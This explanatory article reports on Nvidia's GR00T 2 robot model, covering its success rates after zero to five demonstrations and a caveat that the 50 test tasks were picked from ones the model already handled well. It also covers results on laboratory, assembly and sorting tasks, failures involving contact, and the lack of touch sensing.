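GR00T 2 predicts the next few seconds of video and the movements that would produce them, then makes those movements. Nvidia tested it on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. With no demonstration, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time on average. One demonstration per task raised this to 71 per cent, and five raised it to 95 per cent. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total, and the extra training took about half an hour on one gaming graphics card.

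Nvidia's figures suggest that the slow real-world learning Sutskever pointed to in 2025 is already speeding up, at least for some tasks. But according to Nvidia's own documentation, cited by Infobae, the company chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model already succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time after five demonstrations, which guarantees a high final score. The rise from 40 to 95 per cent therefore shows how quickly the model learns tasks that suit it, but not how many tasks it can learn this way.

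Some of the individual results are still impressive. A robot with two mechanical hands succeeded at four laboratory procedures after training on video of people doing them, without anyone having steered it through them by remote control. A humanoid served popcorn in all 48 of its trials. Robots assembled toys from scattered parts at least 97% of the time when a second AI model divided the work into steps, compared with 71% to 84% without it. However, the second model can be slow. When the robots sorted rubbish, they waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions.

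Most of the failures occur where contact is hard to simulate and video shows too little. GR00T 2 sometimes misses a screw that has gone only halfway in. A humanoid that had to wipe up liquid with a towel under its foot succeeded less than half the time.

GR00T 2 Turbo, a smaller version that runs inside the humanoid, makes a prediction in 124 milliseconds, nearly as quickly as a person tightens their grip on a slipping cup. But GR00T 2 doesn't yet use touch and can react only to what its cameras record. Recording more people with head cameras wouldn't solve this, because they don't capture touch.
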